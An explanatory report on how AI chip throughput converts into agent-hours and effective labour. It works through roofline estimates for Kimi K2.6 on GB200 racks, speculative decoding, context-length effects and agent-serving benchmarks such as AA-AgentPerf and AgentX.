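# Inference compute as a limit on AI labour: how chip throughput becomes working hours, and how far it can scale

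## How chips become working hours

Inference means running a trained AI model to do work. Training comes earlier and sets the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the model. Both happen on accelerators, which are chips designed for the many multiplications that AI models require. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). An AI system can work only while chips are running it, so the number of chips and the amount of work each can handle limit the total hours that AI systems can work.

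The cap matters to forecasters because the number of chips can double in a year, unlike the human population. The research group Epoch AI argued in 2025 that if AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce and the economy could grow many times faster than they do now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) ties the pace of AI progress to the size of the automated research workforce, since a larger workforce would produce better models, which would enlarge the workforce again.

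### Why running a model costs something every time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It writes one token at a time, and each requires a new round of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the amount of arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. Kimi has a trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are used to produce each token. Each of those weights requires one multiplication and one addition, for a total of roughly 64 billion operations per token, not counting the work of relating the new token to the preceding text. A 750-word answer takes about a thousand such rounds.

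Copying the model is a different matter. At half a byte per weight, Kimi fills 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk, and a second copy costs only the time of the file transfer. With people the costs fall the other way: a second engineer takes as many years to educate as the first. An AI developer pays for training once and can then start as many copies as it has chips to run them on, so the scarce thing is chip time. (Copies that run side by side in a batch do share part of the cost, because the chips load the weights once for the whole batch.)

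The chip time a session takes depends heavily on the length of its context, which is all the tokens the model processes as it works, including instructions, documents and its own earlier output. Epoch AI estimates that lengthening the input of each request from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the output of the same chips to one-fortieth.

An agent is one running session of a model that works through a task with tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) describes this work as a cycle. The model reasons, often for thousands of tokens that the user never sees, then issues a command to a tool, waits, adds the result to its context and starts again. The cycle repeats for tens to thousands of steps. The context tends to grow with each step, so an agent deep into a long task puts a much heavier load on the chips than a chatbot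 answering a short question.

An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, whether or not it accomplishes anything. Ten agents that each run for six minutes also make one agent-hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own use of coding agents, measures runtime the same way and counts eight hours as an agent-workday. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this equals 24.8 agent-hours of runtime per human workday, spread over many simultaneous agents, and does not mean that an AI did three days' worth of a person's research.

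### The chain of conversion

The number of agent-hours that a stock of chips yields in a day is a product of four factors:

$$\text{agent-hours} = \text{chips} \times \text{share given to inference} \times \text{agents served per chip} \times \text{hours run}$$

Developers choose how much of their computing power to give to inference, because the same GPU can do either inference or training. Anthropic, for example, contracted for GPUs at the Colossus 1 data centre that had previously been used for training, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI gave about 44% of its computing power to inference and the rest to training and experiments. A developer could raise that share immediately, but work on its next model would start more slowly.

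Agents served per chip means the most agents that can run at once on a chip at an acceptable speed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this by replaying recorded coding sessions on a system and finding how many it can sustain while meeting targets for output speed and the delay before the first token. Its headline figure is per megawatt of power, whereas the calculation here is per chip. The number means little unless the model, context length and speed are stated with it. It also doesn't grow in proportion to the chips' raw computing power. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold while computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

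A chip can run around the clock, but its users usually don't need it to. *How many devs*, a page from the Belgian chip research institute imec, reports that demand for coding help inside many organisations drops to almost nothing overnight and peaks in the mid-afternoon, and that a buyer has to size the hardware for the peak. It cites average GPU utilisation of 15 to 22% for such internal tools, equivalent to about four or five hours a day at full load. A provider with customers in every time zone should have higher utilisation.

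Agent-hours still measure only activity. Effective labour is an attempt to express that activity in hours of human work:

$$\text{effective labour} = \text{agent-hours} \times \text{speed relative to a person} \times \text{success rate} - \text{human hours of directing and checking}$$

Speed here means the hours of human work an agent gets through in one hour of running. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks across several occupations and found that agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The comparison covers only tasks that both completed. Anyone using the figure has to take the success rate from a similar set of tasks, because multiplying the speed on easy tasks by the success rate on different ones gives a result that doesn't apply to either set.

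Agents' success rate varies with the length and type of task. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks unaided when the task would take a person two to four hours, and 35% when it would take four to eight. Across types of work, the rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

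The final subtraction removes the hours people spend setting the task, stepping in when the agent goes wrong and checking the result. OpenAI's September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, so checking can't be skipped. The human hours subtracted must also match the definition of the success rate. They consist of task-setting and checking if the rate counts only unaided successes, but must also include all the time spent steering the agent if it counts assisted successes too.

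The factors also depend on each other. A system can produce tokens faster for each agent by serving fewer agents at once, so combining the highest published number of agents per chip with the highest published speed gives a throughput that no existing system achieves.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, with numbers made up for easy arithmetic, that a company owns 1,000 chips and uses half of them for inference. Each of those chips serves 10 agents at once and runs 20 hours a day. The company can then run 5,000 agents at once, which gives it 1,000 × 0.5 × 10 × 20 = 100,000 agent-hours a day.

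Suppose each agent works four times as fast as a person and succeeds half the time. The agents then attempt 400,000 hours' worth of human work a day and complete 200,000. If people spend one hour directing and checking for every ten hours' worth of work attempted, including failures, they spend 40,000 hours a day. Subtracting this from the completed work leaves 160,000 hours of effective labour a day, as much as 20,000 people provide in eight-hour days.

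| Change to the example | Effective labour (hours a day) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160,000 | |
| Half the chips | 80,000 | −50% |
| Half the agents per chip | 80,000 | −50% |
| Half the speed | 80,000 | −50% |
| Half the success rate | 60,000 | −62.5% |
| Half the human time per task | 180,000 | +12.5% |

Halving the share given to inference or the hours run has the same effect as halving the number of chips. Lowering the success rate has a different effect, because people still have to check the failures, so the benefit shrinks but the overhead doesn't. At a success rate of 10%, the agents complete 40,000 hours of work, people spend 40,000 hours supervising them, and the company gains nothing from its 1,000 chips. The formula still overstates the gain, because it counts a failed attempt as worthless, when a failure that the reviewer misses can do damage.

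### Running agents, replacing workers, raising output

People often confuse how many agents the hardware could run with how many people's work those agents could do, and with how much more an economy would produce as a result. In the invented example, the hardware runs 5,000 agents. That is a fact about chips and models, and it would be true even if every agent failed at every task. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, makes the same kind of claim, giving an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

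The claim that the 5,000 agents do the work of 20,000 people depends on their speed, success rate and supervision time. If they were no faster than a person and had a success rate of 20%, they would do the work of only 1,250 people. The claim also covers only the tasks on which those rates were measured. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for millions of "digital workers", but cautioned that OpenAI could not do the jobs of that many employees because the models of 2025 could not do everything those jobs involve.

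How much the extra labour adds to output depends on the other inputs to production. If all 20,000 workers' worth of effort went into designing vaccines, designs might come much faster, but as Chan and colleagues observe, someone would still have to manufacture the vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. Predicting output therefore requires an economic model as well as a count of workers, and much of the disagreement is about how much output the extra workers would add.

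### What "bottleneck" means

A bottleneck is the input that would raise output most if each input were increased separately by the same percentage. For example, the effect of 10% more chips would be compared with the effect of 10% more reviewers.

In the example above, directing and checking took 40,000 hours a day, or 5,000 people working full time. Suppose the company has only 2,500 such people. They can supervise only half of the work that the agents could attempt, so half of the agent capacity sits idle and effective labour falls to 80,000 hours a day. Buying another 1,000 chips would now add nothing, while doubling the number of reviewers would double the effective labour. Once the company had 5,000 reviewers, chips would be the bottleneck again, and hiring more people would add nothing. In practice, a firm short of reviewers can check less carefully or have agents check each other,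 but relieving one bottleneck still tends to expose another. OpenAI expects this to happen in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of people's effort and compute perhaps mattering more as other obstacles shrink.

Factors other than compute can also limit AI labour, including the capability of the models. Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that AI systems cannot do with any amount of inference compute. More chips running the same models would not help with those tasks, except where they allow repeated attempts and one succeeds. Human review can also be the limit, as the example shows, and so can physical inputs and elapsed time. Laboratory work and factory production take time that extra compute does not remove, and Chan and colleagues give the example of training runs, which can take three months or more however many researchers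 are waiting for the result.

Demand is the remaining possible limit besides compute, and the hardest to distinguish from a compute shortage. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) treats scarce hardware as a hard cap on the number of requests the world can serve, which is right when customers are queuing. Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026 put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second and the capacity of Nvidia's newest chips at 500 million to 20 billion, depending on context length. These ranges overlap too much to show which was the limit at that time, though Epoch AI thought demand was growing faster.

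Price may limit the use of AI agents as well as the supply of chips. Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, says that Meta held back the worldwide launch of its free agent, Muse, because it was "very compute-intensive to run", as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put it. This suggests a shortage of chips. In the same report, Elon Musk attributes the usage limits on SpaceX's agent to the cost of serving it relative to revenue. If he is right, the limit is what users will pay for an agent-hour, and more chips would relieve it only if they made the agent-hour cheaper.

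## Calculating how many tokens a rack of chips can produce

The number of agents a chip can serve depends on how many tokens it can produce per second, which engineers can estimate from the specifications of the chip and the model. The chip performs arithmetic while also reading the numbers it needs from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to it. Either process can limit how quickly the chip produces tokens.

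### Arithmetic and memory traffic

Because the two jobs overlap, each step takes about as long as the slower one:

$$t = \max(t_{\text{arithmetic}},\ t_{\text{memory}})$$

If the arithmetic takes 2 milliseconds (ms) and the memory traffic takes 5, the step takes 5, and a chip with twice the arithmetic speed would still take 5. Engineers describe such a step as memory-bound, and as compute-bound in the opposite case. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states the same rule as a ceiling on speed, known as the roofline:

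$$\text{operations per second} \le \min(P,\ W \times I)$$

Here $P$ is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, $W$ is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and $I$ is the number of operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches.

Epoch AI's May 2026 calculation uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 chips closely enough for them to run one model together. The rack can perform 720 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and it can read 576 terabytes (TB) a second from its 13.4 TB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It can therefore perform 1,250 operations for each byte it reads. Work that requires fewer operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic units idle.

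Running a language model involves two stages, which typically have different limits. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel. The chips can use each reading of the weights for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is usually the limit. The model also saves intermediate results for every token in the KV cache (for "keys and values") so that it doesn't have to recompute them when it processes later tokens.

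The second stage is decode, in which the model generates its answer. For every token, the chips must read the weights again along with the session's whole KV cache, and they do very little arithmetic for the amount of data they read.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many sessions together (the number of sessions is the batch size), so that all of them share each reading of the weights. But each session has its own KV cache, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains, so reading the caches takes twice as long for twice as many sessions. It also takes longer as each context grows.

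### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI applied this to the open model Kimi K2.6, whose weights take up 500 gigabytes (GB). In the main example, every session has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The batch size is $B$.

At 64 billion operations per token, prefill for 8,000 tokens needs 512 trillion operations, which the rack can perform in 0.7 ms. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, adds roughly 0.3 ms. The arithmetic thus takes about 1 ms per session, or $1.0B$ ms for the batch. The rack also reads 500 GB of weights once, in 0.87 ms, and writes 280 MB of KV cache per session, in 0.0005 ms. The arithmetic takes longer than this memory traffic for any batch of more than one session.

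Decode takes 1,000 steps, and each step reads the weights and every session's cache. Reading the weights 1,000 times takes 868 ms regardless of batch size, except that very small batches can read less because Kimi uses only some of its weights for each token. Each session's cache covers 8,500 tokens on average, or about 300 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times adds 0.5 ms per session.

The time that arithmetic takes during decode is less certain. Epoch AI gives it as 0.3 ms per session at one point but uses 0.5 ms in the formula that follows. The weights account for 0.09 ms. Kimi's method of compressing its KV cache means attention needs three to four times as much computation during decode. Scaling up the attention work from the prefill figure and allowing for this brings the total to between 0.3 and 0.4 ms. The 0.5 ms figure is therefore a little pessimistic, but memory traffic takes longer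 than the arithmetic with either figure.

| Stage | Arithmetic (ms) | Memory traffic (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | $1.0B$ | $0.9 + 0.0005B$ |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | $0.5B$ | $868 + 0.5B$ |
| Total | $1.5B$ | $869 + 0.5B$ |

Prefill leaves the memory system mostly idle, and decode leaves arithmetic units idle. A technique known as chunked prefill exploits this by cutting the prefill work of the next batch into pieces and slipping them into the decode steps of the current one. If the overlap is perfect, a full cycle takes whichever total in the table is larger:

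$$t_{\text{cycle}} = \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{ms}$$

The two are equal when $1.5B = 869 + 0.5B$, which gives $B = 869$ sessions. Each cycle produces $1{,}000B$ tokens, so the throughput is $1{,}000B / t_{\text{cycle}}$.

With 100 sessions, the cycle takes 919 ms and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. At the crossover of 869 sessions, it produces 667,000 tokens per second. Adding more sessions doesn't increase this total, because the arithmetic units are fully busy, so with 2,000 sessions each gets 333 tokens per second instead of 767. If the calculation had used 0.3 ms for decode arithmetic, the crossover would be near 1,090 sessions and the maximum output near 770,000 tokens per second, about 15% higher.

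Perfect overlap is a simplification because the attention work for different sessions doesn't merge neatly into shared steps. This matters little at 8,000 tokens but more at long contexts. *InferenceX Articles*, from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches and tests AI chips, describe an alternative in which a provider runs prefill and decode on separate machines and sends the KV cache from the prefill machines to the decode machines. The provider can then tune each group for one kind of work, but has to guess the right ratio of prefill to decode machines.

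### Speculative decoding

Decode spends most of its time fetching weights, so getting more than one token from each fetch can speed it up. In speculative decoding, a small draft model, or an extra module in the main model, predicts the next several tokens. The main model then checks all the predictions in a single step, accepts them up to the first mistake, and continues from there. Checking several tokens together takes more arithmetic per step than generating one, but the arithmetic units are otherwise partly idle during decode.

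Epoch AI estimates that good implementations of speculative decoding triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size. Prefill gains nothing, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times. For example, with 400 sessions and no speculation, the cycle takes 1,069 ms, all of it due to memory traffic. If speculation cuts the number of decode steps to a third, the memory time falls to about 357 ms, but the arithmetic still takes at least 600 ms. The cycle therefore takes 600 ms, and throughput rises 1.8-fold.

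The gain disappears in large batches, where arithmetic is already the limit. In the simplified formula, speculation lowers the crossover from 869 sessions to about 220 but doesn't change the ceiling of 667,000 tokens per second. The actual ceiling may fall slightly, because wrong guesses waste some arithmetic. The main benefit of speculation is that the rack can reach full output with fewer sessions, each running faster.

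### Correcting for real hardware

No rack reaches these speeds. The formula assumes that chips always run at their rated peaks and exchange data instantly. Epoch AI corrected for this using 111 runs from InferenceX, a public set of benchmarks by SemiAnalysis. The runs tested Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture, on Nvidia chips. The uncorrected formula overestimated performance in these runs by a factor of five on average, though by less in the runs with the highest throughput.

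Epoch AI chose the correction's three parameters to fit the predicted delays as closely as possible to the measured ones. Arithmetic runs at 65% of its rated peak, memory traffic runs at 30%, and every decode step has a fixed delay of 5 ms. The 30% figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other.

Without speculative decoding, the fixed delay alone would limit a session to 200 tokens per second. Other tests suggest that such a delay exists. SemiAnalysis calculates that the memory bandwidth of eight B200 chips would allow 3,047 tokens per second for a single user of GLM-5, another large open model. The best result with conventional software on any Nvidia system it had tested was 181 tokens per second at this input length. Specialised software that avoids repeatedly starting and stopping small programs on the chip reached 340 on eight B200s.

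For a full GB200 rack at 8,000 tokens of input, the corrections lower the estimate to about 400,000 output tokens per second. Epoch AI's article gives the uncorrected figure as both 610,000 and 640,000, while the simplified formula gives 667,000. Multiplying these figures by 65% gives between 397,000 and 434,000. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the arithmetic correction, because the estimate assumes a batch so large that arithmetic limits throughput.

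Epoch AI requires each user to receive at least 35 tokens per second, close to what several commercial models delivered when it checked. At that speed, a rack producing 400,000 tokens per second serves a batch of about 11,400 simultaneous sessions.

### Speed for each user against total output

Running smaller batches gives every user faster answers but reduces the rack's total output. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off by searching, at each cost per token, for the combination of batch size and method of dividing the language model among chips that generates text fastest. Unlike Epoch AI's later formula, Erdil's model treats the network between chips as a separate constraint.

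The table shows how steep the trade-off can be, using measurements of Kimi K2.5 to K2.7 on GB200 racks, all with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The results come from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* and its comparison of the same rack with Nvidia's older H200. The costs assume the operator owns the chips.

| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Tokens/s per chip, input and output | Output tokens/s for 72 chips | Cost per million tokens |
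|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13,143 | 105,000 | $0.04 |
| 64 | 8,980 | 72,000 | $0.06 |
| 74 | 6,866 | 55,000 | $0.08 |
| 99 | 1,548 | 12,000 | $0.33 |
| 141 | 733 | 6,000 | $0.70 |

The third column shows the output of a whole rack. SemiAnalysis counts input and output tokens together, and only one in nine is output, so the rack's output is the per-chip figure multiplied by 72 and divided by 9. Going from 50 to 141 tokens per second makes each answer less than three times as fast but reduces the rack's output by about 94%.

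Smaller batches also shorten the wait before an answer begins. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of racks. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user, and nine in ten requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds.

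Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 tokens per second is four to eleven times what the Kimi tests measured. At 50 tokens per second per user, which is not far from Epoch AI's minimum of 35, the measured rack produces about 105,000 output tokens per second. Another ranking, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, gives a lower figure for the same chip at the same speed, equivalent to about 37,000 per rack. Different serving software may explain part of the gap between the two measurements. The counting method may also contribute, because SemiAnalysis divides some figures by only one group of chips when prefill and decode run on separate machines.

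Most of the gap probably comes from batch size. The measured points at 50 and 64 tokens per second had about 1,200 sessions running. With 1,200 sessions and no speculative decoding, the corrected formula gives roughly 120,000 tokens per second, which is within a factor of two of the test results at those points, so the formula is reasonably accurate where there are data. The estimate for 11,400 sessions is an extrapolation, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the highest-throughput runs in its sample used much smaller systems than a full rack.

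A full rack can reach that order of magnitude on easier work. NVIDIA's benchmark page *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists 486,141 tokens per second for the DeepSeek-R1 model on a 72-chip GB200 rack. But the questions in that benchmark are far shorter than 8,000 tokens, so the rack had little prefill to do. It is safer to read 400,000 as what a well-tuned rack might reach with very large batches than as what a typical operator gets.

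### Longer contexts and the world's supply

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the GB300, a version with more memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed. Both belong to its Blackwell generation. At 400,000 tokens per second for the first kind and 600,000 for the second, their combined output would be about 23 billion. Epoch AI's fuller calculation gives 20 billion, and much less for longer inputs:

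| Input tokens | KV cache per session | Sessions that fit in a GB200 rack's memory | World output (tokens/s) | Sessions served at 35 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.3 GB | 41,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 0.9 GB | 14,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 4.5 GB | 2,900 | 500 million | 14 million |

The last column divides the world's output by the minimum speed to estimate the number of possible agents. Changing only the context length lowers the estimate from 570 million sessions with short inputs to 14 million with long ones. An agent in the middle of a coding task is much closer to the long-input figure.

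Most of the fall comes from prefill. Going from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens makes the input 16 times longer, so the arithmetic for the weights also grows 16-fold, from 0.7 to 11 ms per session. Attention relates every token to all the earlier ones, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the length, by a factor of 256, from 0.2 or 0.3 ms to between 50 and 75 ms. Memory traffic per session grows only about 16-fold, so arithmetic becomes the limit at smaller batch sizes. At 25,000 tokens, the batch size where this happens has already dropped from 869 sessions to 130.

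The memory column is calculated from the size of the KV cache, which is about 35 kilobytes per token. One copy of the weights takes 0.5 TB of the rack's 13.4 TB, leaving 12.9 TB for caches. A session with 128,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output ends with a 4.5 GB cache, so about 2,900 such sessions fit. A GB300 rack, with 20.7 TB, could hold about 4,500. These are upper limits, because serving software also needs some memory, and an operator may keep several copies of the weights.

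In Epoch AI's scenario, arithmetic throughput limits how many sessions a rack can serve long before memory does. An output of 500 million tokens per second is about 10,000 per rack, enough for only 300 sessions at 35 tokens per second. The rack's memory could hold nearly ten times as many. The spare memory is useful for agents, which often pause while a tool runs or a person reads the result. A paused session uses no arithmetic, but unless its cache is kept, the model has to process the entire context again when the session resumes. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* notes that long conversations can overfill HBM and force operators to move caches to slower memory or disks.

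"World supply" is also an imprecise name for these totals. The two kinds of rack provide only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, measured by arithmetic speed, so the true stock is larger. But the calculation treats every rack as running inference, when developers use many of them for training and experiments.

### Closed models and cached sessions

The companies with the most capable models don't publish how large those models are, so Epoch AI used an open model, Kimi K2.6. It judges from prices and a guess about profit margins that Kimi K2.6 is considerably smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but probably larger than GPT-5.4 mini. If so, the same racks would produce fewer tokens from the leading models than the table shows, and more from the cheap ones.

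The choice of model can matter more than anything else in the calculation. In NVIDIA's list, the same kind of GB200 rack produces 879,542 tokens per second with gpt-oss 120B, a fairly small open model, and 15,462 with Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. The Llama test also uses long documents as input, so model size explains only part of the 57-fold difference.

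Throughput depends on a model's architecture as well as its size. According to SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, replaces most of its attention layers with ones that keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, so its cache grows much more slowly with context. The memory saving is smaller in practice than in theory because the serving software stores copies of the summary at intervals so that later requests can resume from them.

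A more serious limitation for AI labour is that Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn, with the whole input processed from scratch. Agents usually send the same context again after each tool call, with a little added. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* describes 393 recorded sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, in which the median request had 142,016 tokens of input and only 444 of output. In the larger collection they came from, 99% of the input was already in a cache. The sample leans towards long sessions because it excludes any with fewer than 20 requests, but the pattern is typical of coding agents.

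Caching shifts the limit from arithmetic to memory traffic. If 99% of that median request is in the cache, the model has to prefill only about 1,400 tokens, and the arithmetic falls more than twentyfold. For a model like K2.6, a GB200 rack would take around 5 to 7 ms to do this arithmetic at the 65% efficiency from the calibration. Reading a 5 GB cache 444 times during decoding would take about 13 ms at 30% efficiency, although speculative decoding could bring the two times roughly level. Epoch AI describes long coding requests as "more deeply memory-bound". That fits cached sessions like these, but not Epoch AI's own single-turn calculation, where longer inputs shift the limit towards arithmetic.

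So the figure of 500 million tokens per second is probably much too low for agents that keep their caches between requests, and about right for agents that lose them. Epoch AI has since changed its standard workload. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The index assumes 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones per request, according to a Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In a test with Kimi K3, GB300 chips delivered about half the throughput the new method predicted.

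## Benchmarks of how many agents a chip can serve

The Kimi K3 test showed that formulas like Epoch AI's can be wrong by a factor of two. Benchmarks can measure directly how many agents a chip can serve by adding agents until the chip becomes too slow. Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis have both done this since June 2026, using recorded coding sessions.

### AA-AgentPerf

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test in which each simulated agent works through a real session of an open model fixing a problem in a public code repository. Sessions last up to 200 turns. Requests have 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens, with a mean of about 27,000, and most of the input is history that the model has already processed. Outputs are short, with a median of about 150 tokens according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*.

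According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the software simulates tool calls by waiting for a time drawn from real ones, typically about a second, before it sends the next turn, instead of running the tools. This gives every system the same work, but it also means the results measure only capacity.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model with 1.6 trillion weights, Artificial Analysis set three service levels based on what commercial providers offer:

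| Output speed for each agent (tokens/s) | Longest wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10 seconds |
| 60 | 5 seconds |
| 180 | 3 seconds |

Three quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95% must start within the time limit. The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the largest number that passes. Operators may use cache reuse, speculative decoding and separate machines for prefill and decode, as they would in production.

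NVIDIA published the following results for its GB300 rack and the older H200. The last two rows follow from the first two, assuming an H200 server has the usual eight chips.

| | GB300 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |
| Agents per system (72 or 8 chips) | 4,140 | 11 | |
| Power per chip (watts) | 940 | 540 | 1.7 |

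The speed these agents ran at is unclear. NVIDIA labels the results as meeting a target of 30 tokens per second and lists service levels of 30, 100 and 300, where Artificial Analysis lists 20, 60 and 180. The label of 30 is probably right for these figures. Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the same rack at 20 tokens per second. Multiplying agents by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt at both speeds, which is expected if a fully loaded system divides a fixed output among its agents. At 20 tokens per second, a GB300 chip should therefore serve about 86 agents rather than 57.5.

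The measured 4,140 agents per rack is close to Epoch AI's estimate for inputs of 25,000 tokens, which works out at about 3,500 sessions per rack. The match is partly luck, because Epoch AI assumed a smaller model, which raises the estimate, and no cache reuse, which lowers it.

Artificial Analysis has since stopped searching for the maximum number of agents. By November 2026 it was running newer models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with fixed numbers of agents on each system and plotting total throughput against the speed each agent received. Dividing the new totals by the speed doesn't give the number of agents, because the totals include input tokens read from the cache, which far outnumber output tokens. The June results are therefore still the most direct measurements of agents per chip.

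### Why the gap is larger than the difference in arithmetic

A GB300 chip can perform about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. The H200 doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic and peaks at about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. The GB300's peak is therefore seven or eight times the H200's, well short of 41 times.

Memory probably explains much of the rest. At half a byte per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 800 GB, or 100 GB on each of eight chips. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, as IntuitionLabs notes, which leaves 41 GB for its agents' KV caches. A GB300 has about 288 GB, which would leave 188 GB. The GB300 therefore has about twice the memory but more than four times the room for agents. At a whole byte per weight, the model would no longer fit on eight H200s.

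The links between chips increase the advantage. All 72 chips in a GB300 rack can share one copy of the weights, which takes only 11 GB per chip and leaves 277 GB free. The links also allow much larger batches, which DeepSeek V4 Pro particularly needs because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its weights are divided into many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so it takes thousands of agents to give every expert plenty of tokens at each step. NVIDIA also credits software that sends data between chips while the arithmetic continues, which hides much of the delay from spreading a model across so many chips.

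Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory they occupy and the time it takes to read them. The GB300 can also do its arithmetic in 4-bit format.

Once the caches no longer fit in HBM, performance can fall sharply, because the system has to recompute agents' histories or reload them from the server's slower ordinary memory. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that AMD's serving software took 0.32 seconds to reload a 32,000-token history and about 2.5 seconds to recompute it.

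The pass-or-fail rule also magnifies differences between systems. A system that can barely reach the required speed with a few agents scores close to zero, even though it might serve many more at a slightly lower speed. The same problem affects comparisons of throughput at a chosen speed. NVIDIA measured up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on its new Vera Rubin rack as on the GB300, at 160 tokens per second per user. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found a 5.4-fold advantage over the GB200 with early Vera Rubin samples. They used an older model, DeepSeek R1, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, "up to 30" describes the most favourable point on a curve and shouldn't be used to scale estimates for a whole fleet.

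### AgentX and the effect of memory size

SemiAnalysis' test, AgentX, uses heavier sessions than AA-AgentPerf. The firm recorded its employees' traffic to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, eventually collecting more than 8,000 sessions and 610 billion tokens at a cost of over $3 million. The public test uses 393 of the Claude Code sessions. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input, about three times the mean in AA-AgentPerf.

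About 44% of the sessions launch sub-agents, extra agents that handle part of a task in parallel. These arrive in bursts and start with fresh contexts, so the system suddenly has a lot of uncached text to process. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that AgentX counts a main agent and all its sub-agents as one session, so more requests than sessions can run at once.

To protect its employees' privacy, SemiAnalysis replaces the original text with filler that has the same lengths and patterns of repetition. This preserves the load on the caches but makes speculative decoding unrealistic, because a draft model may guess filler unusually well or badly. SemiAnalysis therefore sets the number of accepted guesses to an average measured on other coding tasks. AgentX runs different numbers of sessions and reports the speed and delay for each, rather than fixing a service level.

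One of its comparisons comes close to isolating the effect of memory. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200, and SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight of each with the same software settings. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* gives these results:

| | Eight B200s | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at once | 196 | 384 |
| Tokens whose caches fit in HBM | 22 million | 43 million |
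| Input found in HBM | 73% | 91% |
| Input found in ordinary memory | nearly 20% | 1.4% |

The B300s held almost twice as many tokens with only 50% more memory because the weights take up the same space on both systems. After loading 800 GB of weights, eight B300s have about 1,500 GB left and eight B200s have about 700 GB. Neither system had to recompute much, since both found more than 90% of the input cached in either fast or slower memory. The extra memory instead let the B300s serve nearly twice as many sessions while rarely needing the slower memory.

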